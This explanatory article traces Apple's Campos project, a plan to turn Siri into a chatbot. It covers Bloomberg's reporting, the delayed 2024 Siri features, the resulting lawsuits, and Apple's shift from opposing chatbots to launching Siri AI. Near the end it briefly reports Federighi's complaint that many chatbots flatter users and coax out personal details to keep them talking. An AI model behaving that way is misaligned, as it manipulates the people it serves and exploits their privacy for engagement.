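# Campos: Apple's plan to turn Siri into a chatbot, and what it released

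## What did Bloomberg report about Siri in January 2026?

Campos was Apple's internal code name for a chatbot version of its voice assistant, Siri, according to Bloomberg. *Apple to revamp Siri as built-in iPhone, Mac chatbot* (Gurman, 2026) made the name public on 21 January 2026. The chatbot would replace the existing Siri interface on the iPhone, iPad and Mac. People would open it as they already opened Siri, by saying its name or holding down the side button, and could then speak or type. Apple planned to show it in June at its Worldwide Developers Conference (WWDC) and release it in September. Apple announced the product as Siri AI on 8 June 2026 and released it on 14 September.

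Gurman reported that Campos would search the web, write text, generate images, summarise information and analyse uploaded files, as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Google's Gemini already did. Because Apple controls the device, Campos would also find a particular song, file or text message, take account of whatever was open on the screen, change settings and work inside Apple's own apps. In one of Gurman's examples, a user describes a photo and asks Siri to find it, then crop it and change the colours. Zac Hall pointed out in 9to5Mac's *Apple reportedly replacing Siri interface with actual chatbot experience for iOS 27* that Apple gives no outside chatbot this much access to the system.

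### Siri before the chatbot

Siri began as a project at SRI International, a California research institute that spun it off as a company. Apple bought the company and built the assistant into the iPhone 4S in October 2011. Early reviewers liked its speech recognition and its use of personal details such as calendar appointments, but complained that people had to phrase their commands stiffly.

The stiffness came from the way such assistants work. When a user says "set a timer for ten minutes", the software turns the sound into text, matches the text to a kind of request its programmers have provided for, picks out the detail it needs (ten minutes) and passes the request to the clock. It sends factual questions to an online service in much the same way. This method is quick and dependable for timers, phone calls and the weather. It fails when a request fits none of the prepared kinds, or fits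 one only in light of something the user said earlier.

A chatbot is a program that holds a continuing conversation, remembers earlier turns and answers open questions. The chatbots that became popular after 2022 run on large language models. A large language model is a neural network (a program whose behaviour comes from training on examples instead of hand-written rules) that has learned to predict text and can then answer questions, write and choose actions. The chatbot remembers earlier turns because the program gives the model the conversation so far with each new message, and the model produces a reply that fits the whole.

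Apple (2026) used a question about the next solar eclipse as an example when it announced Siri AI, and a similar exchange shows how a chatbot differs from an older assistant. Suppose someone asks "When is the next solar eclipse?", gets a date, and then asks, "Will I be able to see it from Chicago?" An older assistant tends to treat the second question as a new request and has no way to work out what "it" means, so it will probably return web links or an answer about something else. A chatbot passes both questions and the first answer to the model, which makes it clear that "it" means the eclipse. The user can then ask how long the eclipse will last or what to wear to protect their eyes without naming the eclipse again.

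By January 2026, Siri could handle more than single commands. Apple added support for some follow-up questions with iOS 11 in 2017, and from iOS 17 in 2023 users could make several requests in a row without calling Siri each time. In 2024 Apple also let Siri pass questions to ChatGPT. But users still couldn't leave a conversation with Siri and come back to it. Hall wrote that Siri already took both voice and text but had "no real continuity between sessions". One of Hall's readers complained that an accidental tap on the screen could lose a ChatGPT conversation held through Siri, and preferred the ChatGPT app for anything complicated.

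The link to ChatGPT arrived as part of Apple Intelligence, Apple's brand for the generative AI features built into its operating systems since 2024. These include tools that rewrite or proofread text, summarize notifications and generate custom emoji. They work within functions that people already use, and Apple had argued that users preferred this to a separate place to chat. Gurman called the 2024 launch "rocky", with features that disappointed or came late, and described Campos as a central part of Apple's attempt to recover.

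### The sources behind the article

Gurman attributed the plan to "people familiar with" it, who asked Bloomberg not to name them because the plans were private. The full article, which Malaysia's The Star and other newspapers reprinted (*Apple to revamp Siri as a built-in iPhone, Mac chatbot*, 2026), does not give the sources' number or positions. An Apple spokesperson declined to comment. So in January, nobody outside Apple and Bloomberg could check the claims.

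Dozens of other outlets ran the story within a day, but they were mostly repeating Bloomberg's article, not corroborating it. For example, the Reuters account on the South African site TechCentral credits Bloomberg for every detail of Campos and adds only that Apple did not immediately respond to Reuters either.

The article carried weight because Mark Gurman wrote it. *Mark Gurman*, a profile on the Apple news site MacRumors, credits him with well over a decade of accurate reporting on the company's product plans. MacRumors often publishes stories based on that reporting, so it is not a neutral judge, but others had reached a similar view early on. Fortune (2015) found Wall Street analysts linking to Gurman's forecast of that year's WWDC, when he was still a student at the University of Michigan and Apple had not invited him to the event.

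Gurman reported some parts of the plan with more certainty than others. He stated the code name, the replacement of the interface and the two kinds of input as fact. The June and September dates were Apple's aims. Apple was still undecided on other points. It was "considering" sharp limits on how much the chatbot would remember about its users, and was discussing with Google whether to run it on Google's servers.

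### The two Siri updates

Gurman described two new versions of Siri, due a few months apart, that are easy to confuse, partly because of Apple's version numbers. Apple previews its next operating systems each June at WWDC, lets developers and then public volunteers test them over the summer, and releases them in September alongside new iPhones. Smaller updates follow through the autumn, winter and spring. Since 2025 the main version number has run slightly ahead of the calendar, so software released between September 2025 and September 2026 has "26" in its name, as iDownloadBlog's *Apple releases iOS 26, iPadOS 26, macOS 26, watchOS 26, tvOS 26* explained when iPhones jumped from iOS 18 straight to iOS 26. In January 2026, iOS 26.4 therefore meant a small update due that spring, and iOS 27 meant the next big release, due that September. Even John Gruber, who follows Apple closely, mistakenly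 placed the version 27 systems in "next year" in the headline of his post about Campos.

According to Gurman, the smaller update would come in iOS 26.4 and add features that Apple had announced in June 2024 and then delayed. Siri would be able to use personal data, read the screen and act inside apps. The update would also improve web search but keep the existing Siri interface, which Campos would change later.

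| | The smaller update | Campos |
|---|---|---|
| Software | iOS 26.4 | iOS 27, iPadOS 27 and macOS 27 |
| Timing, as planned in January | "In the coming months" | Preview in June, release in September |
| Interface | The existing Siri | A chatbot, by voice or typing |
| Main purpose | Deliver the features announced in 2024 | Hold conversations and work throughout Apple's apps |
| Underlying model | A custom model from Google | A more capable custom model from Google |

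Both versions would also draw on a user's own data and on what was on the screen, answer questions with summaries of web pages, and rely on Google. A user who heard that "the new Siri" could find an old message could not tell which version that meant. In *An Actual AiPhone*, M.G. Siegler, a technology investor and writer, described the spring update as putting a new brain behind the old Siri and the autumn one as adding a new front end to match. He expected the first to be "competent (finally)" and the second to be conversational.

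Jason Snell, in Six Colors' *Gurman details Apple two-phase AI rollout*, took the spring update as a sign that the promises of 2024 still weighed on Apple's executives. In MacSparky's *This Is the Year Apple Has to Deliver on Siri* (2026), David Sparks wrote that two fundamentally different versions of Siri within months did not inspire confidence. He said the first looked cobbled together so that Apple could say it had kept its word, and that it might almost be better to skip it and put all the effort into the chatbot.

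### First reactions

Apple's shares rose as much as 1.7 per cent, to $250.83, on the day of the article, and Gurman attributed the rise to the chatbot news in an updated version. The shares closed up only 0.4 per cent, according to Oninvest, a change small enough that it is hard to attribute to any single piece of news. Shares in Alphabet, Google's parent company, were up 2.6 per cent in the afternoon.

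There was little opposition to the chatbot itself among people who write about Apple for a living. Gruber, whose blog Daring Fireball is among the most widely read on the company, wrote in *Gurman Scoops ‘Campos’, Apple’s Codename for a Chatbot-Based Siri* that the reversal was welcome and probably inevitable, because "the chat interface is just too useful". His main complaint about the existing Siri was that users could never go back to its answers, even the good ones, whereas he went back to earlier ChatGPT conversations almost every day. This is a different failing from the one in the eclipse example, because a program could follow a conversation perfectly well and still not save it.

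The disagreements were about the chatbot's form. Gurman had reported that Apple was testing it as a separate Siri app but did not plan to offer that app to customers. Siegler thought this might be a mistake, since iPhone users had learned to use chatbots by opening an app and would probably want a place to find Siri. Snell also liked the idea of a place to find and continue past chats, but thought a blank text box would be a step backward if it became the main way to use anything. These views are compatible, since a text box suits people who know what to ask for but offers little to those who don't know what the software can do. Siri had long had the same problem.

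Siegler worried that the chatbot would suffer if Apple sharply limited its memory to protect privacy while competitors remembered a great deal about their users. Snell was concerned about talk of running the chatbot on Google's servers. He asked whether Google would match the protections of Apple's own system, and what Apple would do if it had to choose between privacy and functionality.

Ordinary readers were more skeptical. The comment with the most votes under MacRumors' *A Siri Chatbot is Coming in iOS 27* (2026) was a joke, "Here's what I found on Gemini", which referred to the way the older Siri often answered with a list of web results. The next was "I'll believe it when I see it". Another reader predicted that Apple would announce the chatbot in June, say "later this year" in September and deliver it in iOS 27.4 the following spring. Sparks also doubted that Apple would deliver, though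 he wanted the project to succeed and thought a private assistant could let lawyers and other professionals bound by confidentiality use AI. He wrote that Apple had the devices and the privacy technology but had "yet to prove they can actually ship it".

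## What happened to the Siri that Apple promised in 2024?

Apple showed the 2024 Siri features at WWDC on 10 June 2024 and released them to the public on 14 September 2026, as part of Siri AI. In the 27 months between, it advertised them, postponed them, rebuilt Siri, changed the people in charge of it and agreed to pay $250 million to settle a lawsuit by iPhone buyers.

### The demonstration and the advertising

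Apple promised in 2024 that Siri would be able to use personal data, read the screen and act inside apps. The personal data, which Apple called "personal context," could come from a user's messages, mail, photos, calendar and files.

In the WWDC presentation, Kelsey Peterson, a director in Apple's machine learning group, asked Siri several questions without saying which app held the answers. She first asked when her mother's flight would land. Siri found the flight details in an email from her mother, checked them against live tracking data and gave an arrival time. Peterson then asked about their lunch plans, which her mother had mentioned in a text message, and how long the drive from the airport would take.

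Apple planned to release the features in iOS 18, due that autumn, according to MacRumors' *Apple Asks Judge to Toss Fraud Claims Over Siri AI, Epic Compliance* (2026). It promoted them with the iPhone 16, which went on sale in September 2024. PhoneArena's *Certain iPhone owners are one step closer to receiving their share* describes an advertisement in which the actor Bella Ramsey needs the name of a man at a party, and Siri finds it by searching Ramsey's mail, calendar and messages.

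The phone on sale could not do this. Apple Intelligence did not arrive until 28 October, and the version of Siri that came with it had a new look, handled ordinary phrasing better and made it easier to type requests, but had none of the three promised abilities.

Many buyers probably cared about the difference. Clarkson, Hart, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Plaintiffs' Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Approval*, cite a Morgan Stanley survey in which prospective iPhone buyers were more interested in an upgraded Siri than in any other Apple Intelligence feature. They are lawyers for customers who sued Apple, so they had reason to choose evidence that helped their case. But they also cite the National Advertising Division, a US industry body that reviews advertising, which found that Apple's phrase "available now" gave people the impression that the new Siri was ready at launch.

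How much of the promised Siri existed in 2024 is disputed. Bloomberg reported that Apple had only a "barely working prototype" when it began promoting Apple Intelligence in autumn 2024, according to Nover's *Apple faces false advertising lawsuit over AI promises*. Apple executives later said the software in the WWDC presentation was real.

### The delay and the change of leadership

On 7 March 2025 Apple announced that it was postponing the features and gave only "in the coming year" as a release date. It also withdrew the advertisements, which had run for several months, according to MacRumors' *Apple to Pay $250 Million to Settle Class Action* (2026).

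A week later Bloomberg reported that Robby Walker, a senior manager on Siri, had told staff at a meeting that the delay was embarrassing. He also said the features worked properly only between two-thirds and 80 per cent of the time. John Gruber of Daring Fireball, who is usually sympathetic to Apple, argued that the company had shown a concept video in 2024 rather than a demonstration, since nobody outside Apple had seen the features work on an actual phone.

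On 20 March 2025 Bloomberg reported that Tim Cook, Apple's chief executive at the time, had lost confidence in John Giannandrea's ability to deliver products and had given Siri to Mike Rockwell, who had led development of the Vision Pro headset. Rockwell would report to Craig Federighi, the head of software engineering. Giannandrea had run both Siri and Apple's AI research until then. Apple had hired him in 2018 from Google, where he led search and AI.

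Giannandrea kept the teams that built Apple's models until December 2025, when Apple announced that he would retire the following spring. Apple hired Amar Subramanya to lead its work on models, research and AI safety. Subramanya came from Microsoft and had earlier spent 16 years at Google, where he led engineering for the Gemini assistant. He too reports to Federighi.

For about nine months, one part of Apple was rebuilding Siri while another built the models it would need. Federighi's group already made the operating systems, and an assistant that reads the screen and acts inside apps depends on them at every step. The new arrangement therefore makes practical sense, but Apple has not released anything that shows how much the old one contributed to the delay.

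### Why Apple started again

Federighi gave the fullest early explanation in June 2025, in an interview with TechRadar and Tom's Guide. He said that Apple had two versions of the new Siri's architecture in mind when it announced the features. It had the simpler version working shortly before WWDC 2024 and was confident it could release it by December, or by the spring at the latest. Engineers spent months improving that version, then concluded that it would never be reliable enough and that they had to switch to the other one.

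Bloomberg also reported that at a staff meeting that August, Federighi described the abandoned version as a hybrid. One system handled the commands Siri already supported, such as setting a timer, and a separate system based on large language models handled the new abilities. The replacement would use a single system for everything.

A hybrid would have been tempting because people already relied on the old command system for everyday requests, and keeping it would have limited the damage if the new part went wrong.

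Requests that need both the language model and the old system cause trouble. If someone says, "Remind me to leave when my mother's plane lands," the language model has to find the flight, but the old system sets the reminder and needs a time, not a description of an event. The software must therefore determine which system should control the request, translate the result for the other, and keep track of what the user meant. If it sends the request to the wrong system at the start, the rest of the work is wasted.

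Requests like Peterson's are also fragile because several steps must all succeed. To say when her mother will land, Siri must identify her mother, find the right email and look up the right flight. If each step worked nine times out of ten (an invented figure) and the failures were unrelated, the whole request would work only about 73 per cent of the time, which is in the range that Walker described.

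Rockwell gave a similar account a year later, at a talk for journalists after Apple announced Siri AI. 9to5Mac's *Apple explains why Siri's major iOS 27 overhaul took so long* reports that he said Apple had built a first version in 2025 by adding tool calling to the existing Siri. Tool calling lets a language model use other software by picking a function that a program offers, such as a search of the user's mail, and filling in the details. Rockwell called this version "sort of incremental". "We had it working," he said, but it wasn't delivering the experience that Apple wanted. The company "tore it to the ground" and chose a design that needed much more extensive changes.

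Federighi and Rockwell agree that Apple had two designs, got the one based on the old Siri working to some extent, and then dropped it for a rebuild. They differ in emphasis. Federighi mostly said the hybrid was too unreliable to release, while Rockwell made it sound more like a choice between an acceptable product and an excellent one.

Federighi's version fits the other evidence better. Software that fails between a fifth and a third of the time is not ready for release, and Apple postponed the features long before it had a better replacement. Rockwell was also speaking at the launch of the replacement, when he had reason to present the delay as worthwhile. His account could still be accurate about the later stages, since he took over Siri only in March 2025 and the hybrid may have improved after Walker gave his figures.

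TechRadar's *'We tore it to the ground'* expressed reservations about both the decision and the explanation. It argued that a company with Apple's talent and experience should have known from the start what a true AI assistant would require, especially with rival models to learn from. It still said Apple was probably right to abandon the incremental version once the company saw the problem.

### The update that arrived without them

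Neither executive's account explains the further delay in early 2026. Apple had abandoned the hybrid long before then, and Bloomberg reported in its January article on Campos that the 2024 Siri features would arrive within months, in iOS 26.4. On 11 February, Bloomberg reported that Siri sometimes failed to process requests properly in testing or took too long. Apple now expected to spread the features over later versions, as PYMNTS's *Apple Asks Judge to Toss Claims It Misled Investors* also noted, with some moving to iOS 26.5 and others to iOS 27.

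No version of iOS 26 included the Siri features Apple promised in 2024. In *iOS 27's new Siri is coming*, Christoffel (2026) was still waiting for them on 1 April and expected Apple to unveil them in June. On 5 May, the buyers' lawyers told the court that Apple expected to deliver more Siri features in future updates. Rockwell presented Siri AI at WWDC on 8 June, and Fortune (2026) said its use of personal context and understanding of apps fulfilled what Apple had first promised in 2024.

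Apple had therefore combined the two Siri updates that Gurman described in January into one, roughly as David Sparks had suggested at the time.

Apple broke its promise to deliver the features with iOS 18, but it kept its later public commitment to deliver them in 2026. The spring date had come from Bloomberg's sources, not Apple. Some outlets still counted February 2026 as a second official delay, and PhoneArena wrote that another delay "was announced".

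### The buyers' lawsuit

Peter Landsheft, who had bought an iPhone, sued Apple in federal court in San Jose on 19 March 2025, twelve days after the company announced the delay. According to Axios' *Apple sued for false advertising over Apple Intelligence* (2025), he argued that Apple's advertisements had created "a clear and reasonable consumer expectation" that the features would be available when the phone was released. Seven related cases were combined with his. The combined complaint, filed in July, was more than 200 pages long and named 69 plaintiffs, who said they would have paid less for their phones, or not bought them, if they had known the features would be missing.

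Apple asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that the plaintiffs had not properly shown that they relied on its claims about Siri. It also said it had already delivered nearly two dozen other Apple Intelligence features and had told customers from the outset that these would arrive over time. The last point fairly describes Apple's announcements, but it is a weaker answer to someone who saw only the Ramsey advertisement, which shows the feature already working.

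The two sides settled before a judge decided between these arguments. They agreed in principle on 8 December 2025, after a second day of mediation, and filed the final terms on 5 May 2026. Apple agreed to pay $250 million and admitted no wrongdoing. *What is the Apple Siri settlement?* (Lake, 2026) reports that Apple told Reuters it had settled "to resolve claims related to the availability of two additional features".

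The settlement covers people in the United States who bought an iPhone 15 Pro, an iPhone 15 Pro Max or any iPhone 16 model there between 10 June 2024 and 29 March 2025. It applies to about 37 million phones. To claim, buyers must state that they expected a new Siri feature when they bought the phone and did not receive it. The basic payment is $25 a phone, but rises to as much as $95 if few people claim and falls if many do.

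The buyers' lawyers may ask for up to $70 million in fees, and they expect administration to cost about $5.4 million. This would leave roughly $174 million for customers, or less than $5 a phone if every eligible owner claimed. But most people ignore such settlements. The newsletter TidBITS calculated that payments would fall to $25 only if owners claimed for about 7 million phones, and would reach the $95 limit if they claimed for about 1.8 million. In November the lawyers told the court that, judging by early claims, people would probably get at least $61.06.

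They chose that figure because their experts had estimated that the advertising led each buyer to overpay by $61.06. Across 37 million phones, this comes to about $2.3 billion, around nine times what Apple is paying. But an estimate prepared for one side of a lawsuit is likely to be high, and the plaintiffs could have lost and received nothing.

In *Delayed Siri Features Settlement*, Tsai (2026) thought $25 was little consolation for someone who had spent more than $800 on a phone because of features that never arrived. He admitted he couldn't think of a good remedy, because offering to take the phones back would not help people who had already got rid of their old ones. Manton Reece, another blogger he quoted, complained that such cases are now mostly about the lawyers.

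Five of the plaintiffs objected to the terms for a different reason. They thought some groups of buyers had much stronger claims than others and should receive more. Judge Noël Wise disagreed, reasoning that the missing features were worth the same on every eligible phone, and gave preliminary approval on 17 July 2026. Her decision, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026), makes no finding on whether Apple misled anyone. Customers have until 21 December 2026 to claim. The final hearing is on 24 February 2027, and nobody will be paid before then.

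### The shareholders' lawsuit

A separate group of plaintiffs says that Apple misled investors. Eric Tucker, a shareholder, filed the first such suit in June 2025, according to MacTech (2026). South Korea's National Pension Service now leads the shareholders' case, and its January 2026 complaint names Cook, Federighi and Peterson, who gave the WWDC demonstration, among the defendants. The shareholders argue that false statements about Siri kept Apple's share price artificially high until the truth about the delay came out. They also make an unrelated claim about Apple's dispute with Epic Games over App Store payments.

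This case depends on what Apple knew, because a company that announces a product in good faith and then runs into technical trouble has not committed securities fraud, even if its shares fall. In February 2026 Apple asked Judge Wise, who is also hearing this case, to dismiss it. Firstpost's *Apple seeks dismissal of fraud lawsuit over Siri AI, Epic injunction* (2026) reports Apple's argument that nothing showed the company knew in June 2024 that the two features would take longer than expected.

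Federighi's account of a working version and a confident schedule would support that defence, but he is a defendant, and the first consumer suits were already under way when he gave the interview. Bloomberg's report of a "barely working prototype" counts against the defence, but it describes the autumn of 2024, when Apple was advertising the features, so it is weaker evidence of what executives believed in June. Internal messages from those months could settle the matter, and the shareholders could demand them if the case went ahead. Both sides had finished their written arguments on dismissal by August 2026, according to Kessler Topaz, the pension service's law firm.

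## Why did Apple resist chatbots, and why did it build one?

In June 2025, seven months before Bloomberg reported on Campos, Craig Federighi and Greg Joswiak, Apple's head of marketing, told journalists in a series of interviews after WWDC that Apple was not trying to build a chatbot. The 2024 Siri features were already late, and Federighi thought the delay had led people to expect something Apple had never offered. He said of a chatbot, "That was never the goal, and it remains not our primary goal" (Ulanoff, *This is what really happened with Siri and Apple Intelligence*, 2025).

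### Apple's case against chatbots

Apple's main argument was that people should be able to get help in the app they're already using. To translate a message with a chatbot, someone has to copy it, open another app, paste in the text and ask for a translation, then do much the same to reply. Live Translation, which Apple (2025) announced that June, offers to translate within the Messages conversation. Spoonauer (2025), in *Apple WWDC Interview*, gave this feature as an example of Apple's wish to "meet people where they are". Federighi told Spoonauer and Ulanoff, who interviewed him together, that Apple didn't want people "going off to some chat experience in order to get things done".

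Built-in features also take less effort to use. A chatbot helps only those who think of asking it and can explain what they want, whereas a button that shortens an email is there for everyone who writes one. Joswiak told Joanna Stern in The Wall Street Journal's *Apple Execs on What Went Wrong With Siri, iOS 26 and More* (2025) that people sometimes used Apple's AI without realizing it, and that this was the aim. According to AppleInsider, Joswiak also told her that there was "no app called Apple Intelligence" and no destination.

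Stern had said that she mostly used competitors' AI products. Federighi didn't see this as a failure, and compared AI to the internet. He said nobody had complained that Apple lacked its own Amazon or its own place to watch cat videos. Apple had made the internet easier to use and benefited enormously from it, while other companies built most of the services people used there. He expected AI to develop similarly, with Siri important for some things and other companies' products for the rest.

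This is the weakest part of Apple's case. Apple's software was never meant to do what an online shop does, but Siri's whole job is to answer questions and carry out requests, as a chatbot does. iPhone owners take questions to ChatGPT that Siri might have answered. Federighi partly accepted this. When Stern said people expected Siri to be at least as good as the competition, he agreed that it ultimately should be.

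Apple had practical reasons for caution too. *Apple needs to bring Siri in from the cold* (Meyer, 2024) pointed to Apple's privacy promises and to language models' tendency to state falsehoods with confidence. Engineers can test a tool that only turns paragraphs into lists more easily than a chatbot that accepts any request, and people would blame Apple for the chatbot's wrong answers.

Meyer also reported that Apple's most advanced language model was not ready in June 2024. Andrew Cornwall, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, thought it probably couldn't match what OpenAI could offer Apple in conversational ability or, more importantly, cost. So Apple may have argued against chatbots partly because it couldn't yet make a good one. If so, its stated reasons were a poor guide to what it would do once it had a better model, even if the argument itself was sound.

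Apple had also long been wary of making customers search. A former colleague of Steve Jobs, Apple's co-founder, told Bloomberg's Mark Gurman and Drake Bennett that Jobs thought Apple should show customers what they ought to want, and didn't believe in leaving them to look for things (quoted in Michael Tsai, *Why Apple Still Hasn’t Cracked AI*, 2025). In the mid-2010s, Apple considered putting a search bar at the top of the iPhone's home screen, but its designers vetoed the idea. A chatbot gives users even less guidance than a search bar about what to type.

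### What Apple built instead

Apple Intelligence followed this thinking closely. With Writing Tools, a user selects some text and asks for a shorter version, a table or, in one of Federighi's examples, a haiku. One of Apple's own models generates the result on Apple's servers, and it appears where the user was writing. Notification summaries likewise appear where people already read their alerts, and custom emoji, which Apple calls Genmoji, appear where they already write messages.

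Apple used OpenAI's ChatGPT for open-ended questions. Joswiak told Stern that Apple had decided to give people access to ChatGPT because it thought it was the best chatbot. By June 2025, Apple had extended its use beyond Siri. ChatGPT could answer questions about whatever was on the screen and make pictures in Image Playground, Apple's image generator. Programmers could use it in Xcode, Apple's software for writing apps, alongside models from Anthropic.

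The partnership with OpenAI gave iPhone owners a capable chatbot without Apple having to build one, but it also got them used to taking their harder questions to another company. According to Tsai's summary of the Bloomberg article, John Giannandrea, then Apple's head of AI, preferred Gemini because he worried about how OpenAI handled privacy, but Apple's corporate development team overruled him.

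### What chat does better

Built-in features only cover tasks that somebody at Apple has foreseen. A couple who want to redo their kitchen have no document to proofread or message to translate, and they may not know what to ask first. They might ask a chatbot what a small kitchen costs, object to the figure, mention that they can do the painting themselves and then ask which jobs to do first. Each answer changes what they ask next, so no designer could have planned a feature for the whole exchange.

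Federighi said many people found chatbots a powerful way to gather their thoughts and brainstorm, and he even thought it reasonable to use one as a therapist. But he doubted that building one was the most important thing for Apple to do. "Time will tell where we go there," he added.

A long conversation is also worth keeping, so the more a product relies on conversation, the more it needs somewhere to store what people said. The couple will want the list of jobs again next week, when the builder comes. The old Siri wouldn't have let them go back to it, which John Gruber of Daring Fireball found maddening. Writing Tools doesn't have this problem, because the rewritten email is the record.

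Federico Viticci's experience with a test version of Siri AI shows how chat and built-in features can support each other. MacStories' *Siri AI and Apple’s Trickle-Up Strategy* describes how he saw a large ship in Gaeta, Italy, held down the iPhone's camera button and took a picture. Siri identified the ship as the Palinuro, an Italian Navy training vessel. This took about five seconds. He estimated that ChatGPT would have taken 20 to 30, mostly because he would have had to open the app and upload the photo. Later he found the conversation in the Siri app and asked about the ship's history. The quick answer supports what Apple said in 2025, but he could continue the conversation later only because Apple had also built the kind of app it had said it didn't need.

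### The pressure on Apple

In its January 2026 report on Campos, Bloomberg attributed Apple's change of course mainly to competition. ChatGPT had passed 800 million weekly users in October 2025, according to the article that The Star reprinted. This shows that a very large number of people were willing to use a separate app, though not that they liked doing so, since many may have turned to it only because their phone's own assistant couldn't help.

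Meanwhile, Samsung, Google and several Chinese phone makers had built conversational AI into their operating systems. This damaged Apple's argument more directly, because Apple had presented built-in AI as its alternative to a chatbot, and its rivals were now selling phones with both.

OpenAI supplied Apple but was also becoming a competitor. It wanted to turn ChatGPT into a kind of operating system and was developing devices under Jony Ive, Apple's former head of design. If people came to rely on ChatGPT for most things, they might care less about which phone they used to reach it, or might buy OpenAI's device instead. Apple could more easily accept other companies selling books and showing videos on the iPhone than a company that might replace the iPhone.

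OpenAI was hiring Apple employees to build those devices. Bloomberg wrote that it had taken several dozen Apple engineers in the months before January 2026, which annoyed Apple's executives. Hartley Charlton of MacRumors, also quoted in *Why Apple Still Hasn’t Cracked AI*, reported that OpenAI hired more than two dozen of Apple's hardware staff in 2025, up from 10 the year before, and that some offers included over $1 million in stock. Apple sued OpenAI and two former employees in July 2026, accusing them of stealing trade secrets. Mark Lemley, a Stanford law professor, said in Reuters' *Apple sues OpenAI, two former employees for trade secrets theft* (2026) that California lets companies hire a competitor's staff, even by the hundred. That freedom would not extend to using confidential documents the new hires brought with them, if Apple can prove this happened.

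Investors also wanted more from Apple. Meyer described them as clamoring for enthusiasm about AI in June 2024. Two years later, Gene Munster of the investment firm Deepwater Asset Management called WWDC 2026 the most important in the conference's history. According to Fortune, he warned that investors would lose more patience if the new Siri disappointed them.

This explanation is plausible, but it comes from outside Apple, which has not endorsed it. It also doesn't fully explain the timing, because Google was already replacing its older assistant with Gemini on Android phones in June 2024, and Apple's executives were still arguing against chatbots a year later.

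Changes inside Apple help explain why it built a chatbot. In May 2025, according to the reports Tsai collected, Giannandrea still doubted that consumers wanted chatbots, but he had already lost control of Siri to Mike Rockwell. When Rockwell joined Apple in 2015, he argued that Siri should be a constant companion and would become the most important way people used their phones. Other executives were pushing for a Siri that could compete with ChatGPT. A chatbot version had improved a great deal over six months of testing, and some of these executives thought it was "on par" with recent versions of ChatGPT.

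A chatbot version of Siri already existed when Federighi said that building one had never been the goal. He wasn't necessarily misleading anyone, because Apple could test a product without having decided to sell it. But the existence of that version makes the words "primary" and "time will tell" look more deliberate. By August he was telling staff that the rebuilt Siri would allow "a much bigger upgrade than we envisioned". At the same meeting, Tim Cook said AI was at least as big as the internet or smartphones, and that "Apple must do this".

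### Veritas and Enchanté

Bloomberg reported in September 2025 that Apple had made an app called Veritas, which let employees try the new Siri technology by typing to it as they would to ChatGPT. They could hold conversations with it and test tasks such as editing photos. Oreskovic (2025), in *Apple finally has an AI chatbot, but you can’t use it*, found it notable that Apple had no plans to release the app to customers. Gurman thought this was a mistake, arguing that Siri had "baggage" and that a separate app would attract more interest than another improvement to an assistant people had given up on.

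Veritas is weak evidence that Apple had changed its mind. Typing to a language model is the simplest way to find out what it can do, so engineers would probably have wanted a tool like Veritas even if Apple had planned to let users reach the model only through buttons.

Enchanté, which Apple's staff have used since November 2025, is better evidence. Filipe Esposito's Macworld article *Inside Enchanté, Apple’s AI chatbot for employee productivity* describes it as an internal assistant like ChatGPT, meant for both everyday work and testing. Employees use it to develop ideas, proofread and answer general questions. They can upload documents or let it read files on their Macs, and it can consult Apple's internal guidelines. According to 9to5Mac's *Report details the AI chatbots Apple uses to boost employee productivity*, it offers Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini as well as Apple's own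 models, and people in every department use it, including the company's leadership. A second app, Enterprise Assistant, answers questions about company policy, such as health insurance.

Apple gave its staff a separate place to chat, much like the one Federighi had said customers shouldn't need, rather than just better writing tools. This didn't commit Apple to a consumer product, and its engineers have unusual needs, but by the end of 2025 its managers could see for themselves what people did with a chatbot at work. In the 9to5Mac article, Chance Miller called Apple's public position "shortsighted" because most people found chat useful for certain tasks.

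### Did Apple reverse itself?

Gruber called Campos a "180° turn". Zac Hall of 9to5Mac saw less of a contradiction, because Apple had objected to a chatbot "on the side" and planned to build this one into the system. That was a fair defence in January, since Bloomberg had reported that customers would not get a separate Siri app. By March, according to MacRumors' *Siri Will Be Your Next Chatbot App on iPhone* (2026), Bloomberg was reporting that Apple would release the app after all, with a searchable list of past conversations.

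Apple announced the app in June 2026, and at a press session that week someone asked Federighi about his earlier remarks. Miller, who was there, gives the full answer in 9to5Mac's *Craig Federighi explains why Apple made a Siri chatbot app after all*. Federighi said Apple saw Siri as a conversational tool that people use in the middle of other things, not as a separate chatbot where they go to "chit-chat". He said Apple had gone "back and forth" over how people should return to old conversations, and settled on an app because iPhone owners already look for things by opening one from the home screen.

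Tom's Guide's *Apple's Craig Federighi on Siri AI* (2026) reports that the executives insisted Apple's focus had not changed. Mark Spoonauer, who wrote it, had also interviewed Federighi the year before. Here is how the executives' statements in the two years compare.

| | June 2025 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Whether Apple is building a chatbot | Never the goal, and still not the primary one | Siri is conversational but not "a separate chatbot" |
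| Where AI belongs | Inside whatever people are already doing | The same |
| A separate app | None for Apple Intelligence | A Siri app for starting and resuming conversations |
| Who handles open-ended chat | ChatGPT, which Apple called the best | Siri, with ChatGPT still available |

Apple has been most consistent about where AI belongs. In TMS's *Talking tech* (2026), Joswiak said he loved it when people used AI without knowing it, and he had told Stern almost exactly the same thing a year earlier. He also said that Siri "was always designed to be your personal assistant" and that people should be able to talk to an assistant naturally. On this view, better conversation improves Siri rather than making it a new kind of product. The analyst Bob O'Donnell, quoted in MacDailyNews' *The real Siri has arrived* (2026), agreed that Apple had returned to the Siri it described 15 years ago and had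 finally made it work.

The product supports some of this. Rockwell showed the journalists how Siri could use several text messages to work out what everyone was bringing to a potluck lunch, then suggest drinks to go with the food. The conversation began with his messages and opened in the Siri app only when he swiped down on the answer for more room.

Federighi also still objects to some of what chatbots do. In an interview covered in 9to5Mac's *Craig Federighi and Greg Joswiak talk Siri AI and more*, he said that many of them flatter people and encourage them to reveal personal details to keep them talking. Apple designed Siri to do the opposite, he said, and it will turn down anyone who wants it as a romantic partner. This complaint is narrower than the one he made in 2025, because it is about how a chatbot should behave, and he assumes that people could mistake Apple's own product for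 one.

The app is harder to reconcile with what Apple said before. People can open it and start a conversation unrelated to anything else on their phone. IDC (2026), a market research firm, describes a "deeper chatbot mode" in which they can attach images and documents, and Viticci found that the app behaved like any other chatbot app. Federighi's reason for building it is good, but it applied equally in 2025, when ChatGPT already let people return to old conversations.

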